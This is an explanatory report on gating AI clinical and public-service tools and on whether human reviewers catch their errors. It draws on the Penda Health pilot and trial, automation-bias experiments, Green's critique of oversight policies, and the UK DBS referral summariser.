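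The calculation also assumes that the reviewers recognise every unsafe output. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had a panel of Kenyan physicians review 1,469 uses of the same version. The panel judged the advice potentially harmful in 115 cases (7.8% of all uses) and saw a major safety concern in 37 of those (2.5% of all uses). Clinicians had at least partly followed the potentially harmful advice in 67 cases, but follow-up found no patient harmed by it.

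Chance does not explain Penda's clean audit, because if 7.8% of outputs were harmful, a random sample of 99 would contain none only about once in 3,000 attempts. The two sets of reviewers probably applied different standards. The panel also looked only at the tool's most detailed form of advice. Its own standard was uneven, because one physician accounted for 10 of the 37 major concerns, and a later check found that many of the 37 were judgement calls, mostly about something the tool had failed to challenge. If only major concerns count, chance is a possible explanation, because at a rate of 2.5% a sample of 99 would contain none about one time in twelve.

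If a condition for moving to the next stage is "no unsafe outputs", it needs a definition of "unsafe" with examples, and reviewers from outside the team that built the system.

### The redesign and the pilot

Clinicians had to press a button to get the first version's advice, and from July to September 2024 they did so in fewer than half of consultations. They often left correct advice unused. In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with a tool that checks the notes automatically whenever the clinician finishes a section. A green tick means the tool found no problem. A yellow bell marks moderate concerns, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red pop-up marks a serious concern, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing but can still overrule.

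During testing, Penda's staff found several faults in the early designs. They had first planned to run the check when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had usually explained the next steps and was reluctant to change them. In another early design, acknowledging a red alert triggered a new check on unfinished notes, which could produce another red alert.

The severity of the alerts depended on written instructions and examples that Penda gave the model. Penda kept a red alert for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, because clinicians need them to choose tests and reach a diagnosis. It relaxed the rule for incomplete patient histories because, although those alerts were reasonable, acting on all of them would have required a bigger change in how clinicians worked than Penda thought practical.

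Penda's leaders approved a wider pilot partly because the audit had found nothing unsafe. But the audit covered the old version, which had different instructions and reached clinicians in a different way. Penda had tested the new version extensively, but a decision to move to the next stage should be based on results from the version about to go live.

The pilot began on 30 January 2025. Penda randomly assigned half the clinicians in each clinic to use the tool. In total, 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it took part. For clinicians without it, the tool ran silently and logged the alerts they would have seen. Penda treated the first month as an induction period, in which clinicians got used to the tool and Penda's staff fixed what problems they could.

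Some problems appeared only then. When many clinicians used the tool at once, responses slowed so much that advice came too late, so Penda rewrote the software to bring the average response time under three seconds. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) adds that the tool raised alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take.

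### The "left in red" rate

Penda's main measure of whether clinicians acted on alerts was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's last check of any section was still red. At the start, the rate was 35–40% both for clinicians who could see the red alerts and for those in the silent trial, who could not. The first group was therefore resolving hardly more problems than the second.

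Penda reviewed the red alerts, judged them generally sound and concluded that clinicians were not acting on good advice. That was probably true, but the rate also includes alerts that clinicians never saw, and early in the pilot the red alerts did not always appear. A deployer that uses this rate should also log whether each alert appeared on screen.

From March, respected colleagues coached clinicians on the tool, and managers praised those who used it well. Penda also told each clinician their "left in red" rate and how it ranked among their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among the others. Without the silent trial, Penda could not have ruled out that patients had become easier to treat. Penda had also made the tool more reliable, so the comparison does not show how much of the fall came from coaching.

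Ranking clinicians by how often they follow a tool's advice also pressures them to follow it when it is wrong. A low "left in red" rate is good only if the alerts are right. Physicians who later rated the visits found treatment errors in 68% of those left in red for treatment and in 34% of those that ended green. For the choice of tests, they found errors about equally often whatever the final colour, so a lower "left in red" rate for tests would have meant little.

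### What the pilot found

In a study by Korom and colleagues, 108 physicians reviewed 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. The table shows how much less often they found an error when the clinician had the tool, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Type of error | Induction month | Main period, March and April |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% fewer (5% to 27%) | 32% fewer (22% to 41%) |
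| Choosing tests | 14% fewer (3% to 24%) | 10% fewer (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 6% fewer (6% more to 17% fewer) | 16% fewer (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 4% fewer (3% more to 11% fewer) | 13% fewer (7% to 18%) |

In the main period, there was about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. If Penda had judged the tool after its first month, it would have had no clear evidence of better diagnosis or treatment. A gate therefore has to specify when measurement starts. A deployer can reasonably exclude an induction month if it decides to do so beforehand, but not after seeing a disappointing result.

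The physicians rated notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be chance, and Penda reached only about 40% of patients. Visits with the tool also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0, and the extra time matters more when a system covers everyone.

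The study's headline figure of 39,849 visits is probably a mistake. The two groups add up to 39,579, and OpenAI's web page lists one group as 20,859 instead of 20,589, which produces the higher total. The difference is too small to affect the findings.

Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the pilot, seven about patients whose clinician had the tool and five about other patients. Penda's reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had created a new danger. In three cases the tool had failed to suggest a safer option, including one in which a pregnant patient received a drug that is unsafe in the first trimester.

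Two of the reports concerned deaths. One was the death of an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician was in the group with the tool. The tool produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because the death happened early in the induction month, before Penda recorded acknowledgements and while red alerts were still unreliable. Penda could have required reliable alerts and a record of who had seen them before the pilot began.

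The other patient who died was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinician did not have the tool. It was running silently and had logged several red alerts to examine the heart and lungs more closely. The reviewers judged in hindsight that both deaths might have been preventable if clinicians had seen the alerts and followed them. However, about 40% of visits without the tool ended with a red alert, so an alert did not mean that a patient was in exceptional danger. Even so, anyone planning a silent trial should decide whether someone will read the most urgent alerts as they arrive, and what that person may do. Acting on them would slightly weaken the comparison.

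OpenAI had a direct interest in the result. It made the model, paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI, and ten others worked at Penda. Random assignment and blind rating limit how much these interests could have shaped the main results. They offer less protection for the safety reports, which Penda's own staff reviewed.

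### The randomised trial and rare outcomes

A second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), tested whether patients did better when their clinicians had AI Consult. It ran in 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025, with Gates Foundation funding. The study enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Several authors worked at Penda, but independent physicians judged the outcomes without knowing which patients' clinicians had the tool.

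The researchers defined the main outcome in advance as treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, an unplanned move to emergency care, and death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimated odds of failure were instead 23% lower with the tool. The confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit.

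The tool did improve the treatment plans clinicians wrote. The physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they rated a plan as appropriate were 71% higher with the tool. They also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice in 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Unlike the earlier pilot, the trial added no incentives for using the tool, which may have weakened the tool's effect.

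The trial was large, but the researchers had planned it to detect only a halving of the treatment failure rate, from 2% to 1%. One reason it needed so many patients is that patients of the same clinician tend to receive similar care, so each additional patient adds less information. To allow for this, the researchers enrolled 1.5 times as many patients as they would have needed if cases were independent.

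Studying rarer outcomes requires far larger samples. Six patients died during the trial, or about 6 in 10,000. A study would need about 157,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 3 in 10,000, even before allowing for similarity among each clinician's patients. The trial's follow-up calculations suggested that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of its senior authors, put the number at about 139,000 in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*.

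Few deployers will ever have a pilot that large. A small pilot cannot detect a rise or fall in deaths, so almost no system could produce the evidence to pass a gate that required fewer deaths, and almost any system would pass one that required only "no significant increase in deaths". A gate should instead rest on more frequent events that lead to deaths, such as missed danger signs or unsafe prescriptions. Each death still needs investigating, and a single death can justify a pause. The trial's independent safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending or ending the trial.

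### How gates fail

The trial shows how easily people can choose a pass value after the results are in. AI Consult did not succeed on the outcome the researchers had fixed beforehand. The University of Birmingham, where some of them work, headed its announcement *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, which is accurate but concerns a secondary outcome. NPR reported a "23% decrease in treatment failures", which is the adjusted estimate, but the actual share of failures was slightly higher with the tool. A deployer with no written gate could pick either finding and declare the pilot a success.

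Mateen told NPR that he was working to bring the tool to health systems around the world. There is a reasonable case for doing so, since the model cost four US cents per patient, the physicians preferred the treatment plans, and the trial found no sign of harm. But that case does not depend on whether patients did better, which is what the trial set out to test. Anyone who wants to expand on those grounds should write a new gate and have someone sign it.

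A system can also pass a stage misleadingly if the pilot sites are unusually good. By September 2024, clinicians at Penda's Kangemi clinic used the first version of AI Consult in 81% of consultations, compared with 41% at its Umoja 2 clinic. A pilot at Kangemi alone would have suggested about twice the uptake that Umoja 2 achieved, even though both clinics belonged to the same company and used the same software.

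Penda as a whole is also unusual in having good digital records, regular audits and staff who are used to feedback, and a clinic without these might not get the same results. Penda's results could also understate how much the tool would help elsewhere, since Agweyu and colleagues suggest that Penda's high standards left the tool less to improve. A deployer can guard against unrepresentative results by choosing pilot sites at random, or by including at least one where it expects trouble.

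Pilots can also expand without anyone deciding that they should, as staff get used to the system, other offices ask for it and the licence comes up for renewal. Continuing a pilot often requires no decision, so someone has to deliberately choose to stop it, as Amsterdam did with its welfare model after a live pilot.

A gate can reverse this by giving the pilot an end date. In the benefits office, the tool would return to silent running after twelve weeks unless the system owner had signed off on the next stage. Silent running keeps the data coming in while the owner decides. It is also practical, since Penda's software ran live for some clinicians and silently for others in the same clinic. The owner should sign off on a stated number of cases as well as a version of the tool, because a pass at 1,000 applications a week does not show that reviewers can keep up with 10,000.

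## Why human reviewers miss a system's errors

A stage gate can show how often a tool is wrong, but the number of wrong decisions after the tool goes live also depends on what reviewers do with its output. The EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, calls human oversight meaningful when it is "active involvement that improves the quality of the decisions taken by the system". By that definition, a reviewer who reads every file but doesn't improve the decisions provides no meaningful oversight.

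### Working out whether review helps

Reviewers correct some of a tool's errors, but they also overturn some outputs that were right. Suppose the tool is wrong in a share *e* of cases, reviewers catch a share *c* of those errors, and they wrongly overturn a share *f* of the correct outputs. The errors they miss make up *e* × (1 − *c*) of all cases, and the errors they introduce make up (1 − *e*) × *f*. Together these give:

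final error rate = *e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*

In the invented benefits office, the tool is wrong in 10% of cases. Suppose reviewers catch half of its errors and overturn 5% of its correct recommendations. Out of 1,000 applications, they fix 50 of the 100 wrong recommendations and wrongly overturn 45 of the 900 correct ones. After 1,000 reviews, 95 decisions (9.5%) are wrong, five fewer than if the office had followed every recommendation.

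Almost half of the reviewers' 95 overrides were mistakes, but the office's weekly figures would still look good. Because the number of overrides was close to the tool's 100 errors, a manager could easily conclude that reviewers had caught nearly all the errors.

Review lowers the error rate only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*, where *e* is the tool's error rate, *c* is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers reject, and *f* is the share of correct ones they reject. If the tool is wrong in 10% of cases, reviewers must be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a correct one; if it is wrong in 2%, more than 49 times as likely. More accurate tools are therefore harder to improve through review. Reviewers who reject 5% of correct recommendations cannot improve a tool with an error rate below about 4.8%, even if they catch every error.

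The formula assumes there are only two possible answers, such as "pay" and "investigate", so that rejecting the wrong one produces the right one. A doctor choosing among many diagnoses may reject a wrong one and settle on another wrong one. The formula also counts all errors equally. If the 50 corrected errors would have put entitled people under investigation, and most of the 45 new ones are small overpayments, the review may well be worth doing. The office can allow for this by estimating *c* and *f* separately for each kind of recommendation.

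Estimating either number requires knowing the right answer, and people sometimes disagree about what that is. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of fairness in hiring. A provider may build its tool to satisfy one statistical measure of fairness, while EU discrimination law depends more on context and on judges' intuition. A reviewer who departs from the tool may then be wrong by the provider's standard but right under the law, so it is hard to say whether a reviewer who follows the tool shows automation bias.

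### Experiments with wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes, with optional advice from GPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. The trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomly assigned half of them to receive advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Assessors who did not know which group each doctor was in scored these doctors' diagnostic reasoning at 73% on average, compared with 85% for doctors who received error-free advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20).

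That average probably understates the effect of a wrong answer, because half of the cases contained no error and, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all. But no group worked without AI, so the trial cannot show that flawed advice was worse than none. An earlier simulation with 223 health professionals included that comparison. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were unaided.

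The problem persisted with a newer model. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 doctors, again planted errors in three of six cases, this time in advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Doctors who also saw a warning signal about doubtful answers scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the advice alone. The warning may have prompted some doctors to look for errors they already knew enough to spot, or they may simply have deferred to it.

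Specialists can also miss a system's errors in their own field. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score on the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists scored 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

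*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI system with naturally occurring errors. Forty-six dermatology doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After seeing the answer from CORA, a language model that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports, they could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

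The study's counts imply that CORA was right 87.5% of the time, so the doctors' final answers were less accurate than those of the system they were checking. When CORA was wrong, the doctors gave the right final answer in 31 of 92 cases, and in all 31 the doctor had known the answer before seeing CORA's. When CORA was right, they still gave a wrong final answer in 67 of 644 cases, mostly by sticking to an earlier mistake.

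The table applies the formula to both studies. Here an "overturned" output includes any correct answer that the reviewer did not adopt.

| Reviewers | System's error rate (*e*) | Errors caught (*c*) | Correct outputs overturned (*f*) | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits office (invented) | 10% | 50% | 5% | 9.5% |
| Least experienced radiologists | 30% | 20% | 20% | 38% |
| Most experienced radiologists | 30% | 46% | 18% | 29% |
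| Doctors using CORA | 12.5% | 34% | 10% | 17% |

Other trials fit this pattern and show that pairing a doctor with an AI does not guarantee better results than the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials by Goh, Everett and colleagues. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In the other two, doctors with AI did better than doctors without it but did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

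Applying these catch rates to a real clinic or office would be a mistake. Researchers plant errors in 30% or 50% of cases to have enough to study, and a tool that was wrong that often would probably lose its users' trust. Written cases also give the doctor and the system the same facts, whereas a doctor in a clinic can examine the patient.

### How errors get past a reviewer

AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, describes several reasons clinicians could miss AI errors. People monitor automated systems poorly, especially reliable ones, and become less vigilant when errors are rare. A plausible suggestion makes it harder to think of alternatives, and people favour output that agrees with what they already believe.

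A benefits reviewer who handles 30 files a day would receive about three wrong recommendations a day from a tool with a 10% error rate. If the provider cut that rate to 1%, the reviewer would receive one about every three days, among roughly a hundred files that needed no correction. So a more accurate tool may lower *c* while also making a higher *c* necessary.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) separates errors of omission from errors of commission. A reviewer makes an omission error by overlooking a problem because the system did not flag it, and a commission error by acting on a wrong output and ignoring evidence against it. If the benefits tool wrongly recommends "pay" and the reviewer agrees, that omission error is likely to last longer than a needless investigation, because nothing prompts anyone to look again.

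Giving reviewers explanations so that they can check the system's reasoning has had mixed results at best. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not correct this. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, whose accuracy fell when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. It also cites work by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that explanations can reduce over-reliance when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people have an incentive to get the answer right.

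Citations also both helped and misled doctors in the dermatology study. Chanda and colleagues asked the doctors whether each cited source supported CORA's answer. When CORA was right and the doctor had been wrong, doctors switched to the right answer 77% of the time if they saw support in the citations and 34% of the time if they saw none. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support, but in only 8 of 23 if they saw support.

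These last numbers are small, and nobody randomly assigned the citations. CORA's wrong answers may have looked well supported mainly on the harder questions, where doctors were less sure of themselves anyway. Still, the doctors did what someone told to "check the sources" would do, and it often led them to the wrong answer. CORA had selected the sources it displayed, so reading them was not an independent check.

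### Rejecting good advice and absorbing bias

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a system that discriminates. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes to represent job performance, and decided how much of an investment's proceeds to return to the lender to represent loan repayment.

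The researchers then trained models to predict the results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The "fair" models did not use gender or nationality.

Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between the applicants in 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done. The researchers randomly assigned 460 to work without AI, 474 to receive advice from a fair model and 477 to receive advice from a generic one. They told the last group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

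The professionals followed the generic models as readily as the fair ones. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. They lost that preference with a fair model and favoured men with a generic one. The generic models also biased their choices against Italian applicants.

Yet the professionals followed neither kind of model closely. Even when the advice clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a system's advice even when it is good, and contrast it with automation bias.

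These professionals rejected a great deal of useful advice and still absorbed the models' bias, so a deployer cannot treat a high override rate as proof that reviewers think for themselves.

The models were trained on the results of the same applicants they advised on, so their advice was better than it would be for new applicants. The finding about bias does not depend on that advantage, but it may not carry over to real hiring, because professionals may take more or less care with a real vacancy than in an online experiment with small payments.

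### When reviewers catch errors

The best evidence in favour of human review comes from an older study. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a tool to help workers on its child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. The tool used public records of the family's past contact with welfare services, the courts and other agencies to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. Workers needed a supervisor's approval if they decided not to investigate one of the highest-risk cases.

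The county later discovered that database queries sometimes returned zero when a family did have a record, so the tool had shown some workers the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones shown. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

Unlike the faulty tool, the workers had heard the caller and could open the family's records themselves. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), which summarises the study, emphasises that they could see the correct history. A worker who read about three earlier investigations had good reason to doubt a low score, even without knowing the tool was faulty.

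Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so workers rarely saw a badly misleading one. A score counted as wrong if it differed from what the model should have calculated, and the study did not establish whether each decision was right for the child. The result shows that reviewers can notice corrupted data when they have the original data. It is weaker evidence that they can notice errors in a model's reasoning, where the model reaches a wrong conclusion from correct data.

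Recent medical trials offer some support. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed cases with and without an AI model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. In 32 observations, the pathologist was less accurate with the model than without it, and in 12 of those the pathologist had adopted a wrong output. This is much less harm than in the mammography experiment. Pathologists may have found the model's own errors easier to recognise than errors written by researchers.

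*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes whether a chatbot had assisted the consultation. They did little better than chance. This is evidence that doctors did not copy the chatbot wholesale, but the result would have been the same if they had ignored it. The comparison also did not separately examine cases in which the chatbot was wrong.

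### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies that call for a person to oversee government algorithms. The policies rarely cited evidence that such oversight works. He concluded from existing research that people mostly cannot provide this oversight reliably, even though governments rely on it as a safeguard.

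Green's second and more original argument is that promising human review may lead an agency to adopt an algorithm it would otherwise have rejected. Officials and the public have good reasons to object to some algorithms, such as high error rates, bias, or rigid rules for decisions that should consider a person's circumstances. Promising that a human will make the final decision reassures them without fixing these problems. When the algorithm does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworker who signed the decision.

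According to the EDPS, IBM's Watson for Oncology sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments, and its providers assumed that oncologists would catch these errors. Many oncologists lacked the time or the understanding of the system to challenge it. The EDPS compares blaming reviewers for such failures to blaming aviation accidents on "pilot error", a label that can hide poor training, bad procedures and badly designed controls.

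One reply to Green is that unreliable review can still be useful. If the benefits office's reviewers caught only half of the tool's errors but overturned just 1% of its correct recommendations, the final error rate would fall from 10% to 5.9%, or 41 fewer wrong decisions in every 1,000. The value of review depends on how *c* compares with *f*, and the child-welfare study suggests that the comparison can be favourable in a real public service.

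Another argument for human reviewers has little to do with average accuracy. Situations arise that the designers of benefit rules and hospital protocols did not foresee, and a person can consider facts that are not in the data. Green accepts much of this argument, and he does not want governments to hand decisions to algorithms or to give up algorithms altogether.

He proposes "institutional oversight" instead. An agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the tool improves people's decisions. It could not use the tool until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. The EDPS describes a related proposal by Laux, who would design oversight on the assumption that reviewers will sometimes be biased or careless. Organisations would rotate supervisors, involve several people in decisions,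 publish tests of how well the oversight performs and let people challenge the results in court.

The experiments since 2021 mostly strengthen Green's first claim, at least for wrong advice about written cases. They do not show that oversight must fail, and the Allegheny workers are a counterexample. But Green is right that a deployer that wants credit for human review should have to show that its reviewers catch errors, just as it must show that the tool is accurate. Whether the public should also approve each tool in advance is a political question that measuring reviewers cannot settle.

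### What reviewers need

The EDPS draws on work by Sterz and colleagues, who say that a reviewer needs a way to intervene, relevant information, the freedom to override and intentions that fit the role. The studies and cases here suggest similar but more practical conditions. The evidence for these conditions is uneven, and much of it comes from failures in which several of them were missing at once.

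Independent information is probably the most important condition. If reviewers see only the tool's output and the data behind it, and are no better than the tool at interpreting that data, their disagreements will be close to random. Random overrides raise the error rate of any tool that is right more than half the time. The child-welfare workers could compare the score with the call and the original records. In the benefits office, the equivalent would be the bank statements and a phone call to the applicant. No experiment described here randomly assigned some reviewers to receive extra information, so the support for this condition comes from the Allegheny study and the reasoning above.

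Reviewers also have to be competent in the subject. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a small randomised simulation in which 20 radiology trainees judged written breast imaging cases alongside AI risk estimates. The odds of automation bias were about one-eleventh as high for the more advanced trainees as for their juniors, though with so few participants the true difference could be much smaller. Experience gives only limited protection, since even the most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment got more than half of the wrongly labelled images wrong.

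General training in AI protects less well. Doctors in the Pakistan trial had learned how to evaluate a language model's output, but flawed advice still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. Reviewers also need to find out when they were wrong. Participants in the hiring experiment complained that they got no feedback on their decisions or the AI's, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override it. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of that experiment, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

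Reviewers can use what they know only if they have enough time. Earlier research that De-Arteaga and colleagues reviewed found that time pressure and complex tasks can both increase over-reliance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. Suppose a proper check in the benefits office takes 15 minutes. Checking 1,000 applications a week would take 250 hours, or about seven full-time reviewers, and checking 10,000 would take about 70. If the office kept only the original seven, each file would get 90 seconds, which is too little time to open and understand a bank statement.

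Reviewers need both formal authority to override a system and the freedom to use it in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. According to the EDPS, advisers could formally override the algorithm, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Under Allegheny County's milder rule, workers needed a supervisor's agreement to depart from the tool in the highest-risk cases, and they still departed from wrong scores more often than from right ones.

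Reviewers must not suffer for overriding a system. The EDPS notes that they may hold back for fear of the consequences if the system later proves right. A caseworker who rejects a correct recommendation has to defend that decision alone, while one who follows a wrong recommendation can blame the tool. Targets can also discourage reviewers from intervening, even without any threat. Under Robodebt, the Australian government's automated scheme for recovering supposed welfare overpayments, staff were formally responsible for checking debt notices, but investigations found that many processed them without proper review, under internal targets that rewarded volume over accuracy.

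A reviewer's employer can create this pressure without meaning to, as Penda did when it ranked clinicians by unresolved alerts. In interviews after the hiring experiment, professionals said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. If the benefits office measures only how many files its reviewers close per day, they will reasonably conclude that their job is to close files.

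## Designing the review step and testing whether it works

A deployer chooses when reviewers see a system's output, which cases they check, how long they have for each, and what they must record. It can test these choices just as it tests the system's accuracy.

### Staff who read the AI's account first

The UK's Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) keeps the lists of people barred from working with children or vulnerable adults. Employers refer people to it, and triage caseworkers review each referral first. In October 2026 the DBS published a transparency record for a tool that summarises these referrals. The government's guidance, *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*, calls for a record of any tool that significantly influences decisions with public impact. The Home Office had published no such records for its asylum tools, according to Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum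 Decisions* (2026).

*An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes at length from the DBS record on a tool that reads the evidence in a referral and writes a summary with citations to the original documents. The summary is added when a caseworker first opens the case, so staff can read the summary before any of the evidence. The DBS states in the record that caseworkers "still review the evidence and make all decisions as before". About 16 caseworkers handle roughly 1,200 cases a month.

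That is three or four cases a day for each caseworker, or about two hours per case if they did nothing else, so the workload alone does not stop anyone from reading the file. This could change if the DBS came to rely on the summaries to manage with fewer staff.

The DBS lists over-reliance as a risk. Its remedies are training, guidance, mandatory review of the source material, management oversight and quality assurance. Illingworth objects that these only amount to telling people to rely on the tool less. That is not quite true of quality assurance, which can find omissions if the checker reads the whole file without the summary.

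His point about the automated checks is stronger. The checks test whether the summary follows from the passages the tool retrieved. If the tool never retrieved a page describing an earlier allegation, the summary can still pass, and every citation in it will lead to a real passage.

An omission is most dangerous when it leads a caseworker to close a case. Someone the DBS is minded to bar sees the information against them and has eight weeks to respond. They may also win an appeal, as in *PEO v Disclosure and Barring Service*, where the Upper Tribunal found that the DBS had made mistakes of fact. But a person whose case the DBS wrongly closes has no reason to object.

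The DBS tested the tool on invented data, then on 15 redacted training cases and about 140 real ones. Illingworth found no published accuracy figure. By the same calculation as for Penda's audit, even if all 140 summaries had been complete, the tool could still leave out something important in about 2% of cases, or about 25 referrals a month.

### Deciding before or after seeing the output

The DBS could instead have caseworkers read the file and record a provisional decision before the summary appears. Their first judgement would then be independent of the tool. The DBS would also learn how often caseworkers changed their decisions after reading the summary, and an expert could check whether the changes were improvements.

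Reading the file first has drawbacks. It uses up much of the time the tool was meant to save, and people tend to defend their first answer. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, some doctors stuck to an early mistake that the AI could have corrected.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it matters if 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays made their own judgment before or after seeing the AI's advice. Those who had to decide first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Deciding first made them more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad, and it did not slow them down.

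Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice, including asking for their own answer first (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021). In their online experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a deployer that chooses a design by surveying staff satisfaction may choose a less effective one.

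Penda's AI Consult already works in this order, since it checks notes that the clinician has written. A deterioration alert cannot, because its purpose is to draw attention to a patient nobody was assessing.

If a benefits office cannot initially hide the AI's output from reviewers in every case, it could do so in a random tenth of cases. With 1,000 applications a week, this would give the office 100 independent first decisions to compare with the final ones.

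### Reviewing every case or only some

Some workloads are too large for people to check every item immediately. *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* describes a tool that the UK's welfare ministry, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), uses to process about 25,000 scanned documents a day and flag people who may need urgent help. Staff would need 2,500 hours a day to read them all at six minutes each.

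The law limits this option for decisions about individuals, because a decision that nobody reviews counts as automated. Where the law allows it, the deployer still needs to know whether the cases the system rates as doubtful are the ones it gets wrong.

Two AI systems with almost the same accuracy can need very different amounts of human review. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used 750 questions about past patient records to look for the rule that would send the fewest AI answers to clinicians while still meeting an accuracy target. Without review, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, clinicians would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. That target was low for medical work, since it allowed almost one answer in four to be wrong. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which sells AI services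 to businesses.

The benefits office can work out whether selective review would help. Suppose it has 100 reviewer hours for 1,000 cases, of which the tool gets 100 wrong. Suppose also that reviewers would catch 50 errors if they spent six minutes on every case, or 80% of the errors in the 300 least certain recommendations if they spent 20 minutes on each of those instead. If those 300 cases contain 70 errors, reviewers catch 56. If they contain only 50, reviewers catch 40, which is fewer than if they had checked every case. The office can use a silent trial to estimate how many errors the least certain cases contain.

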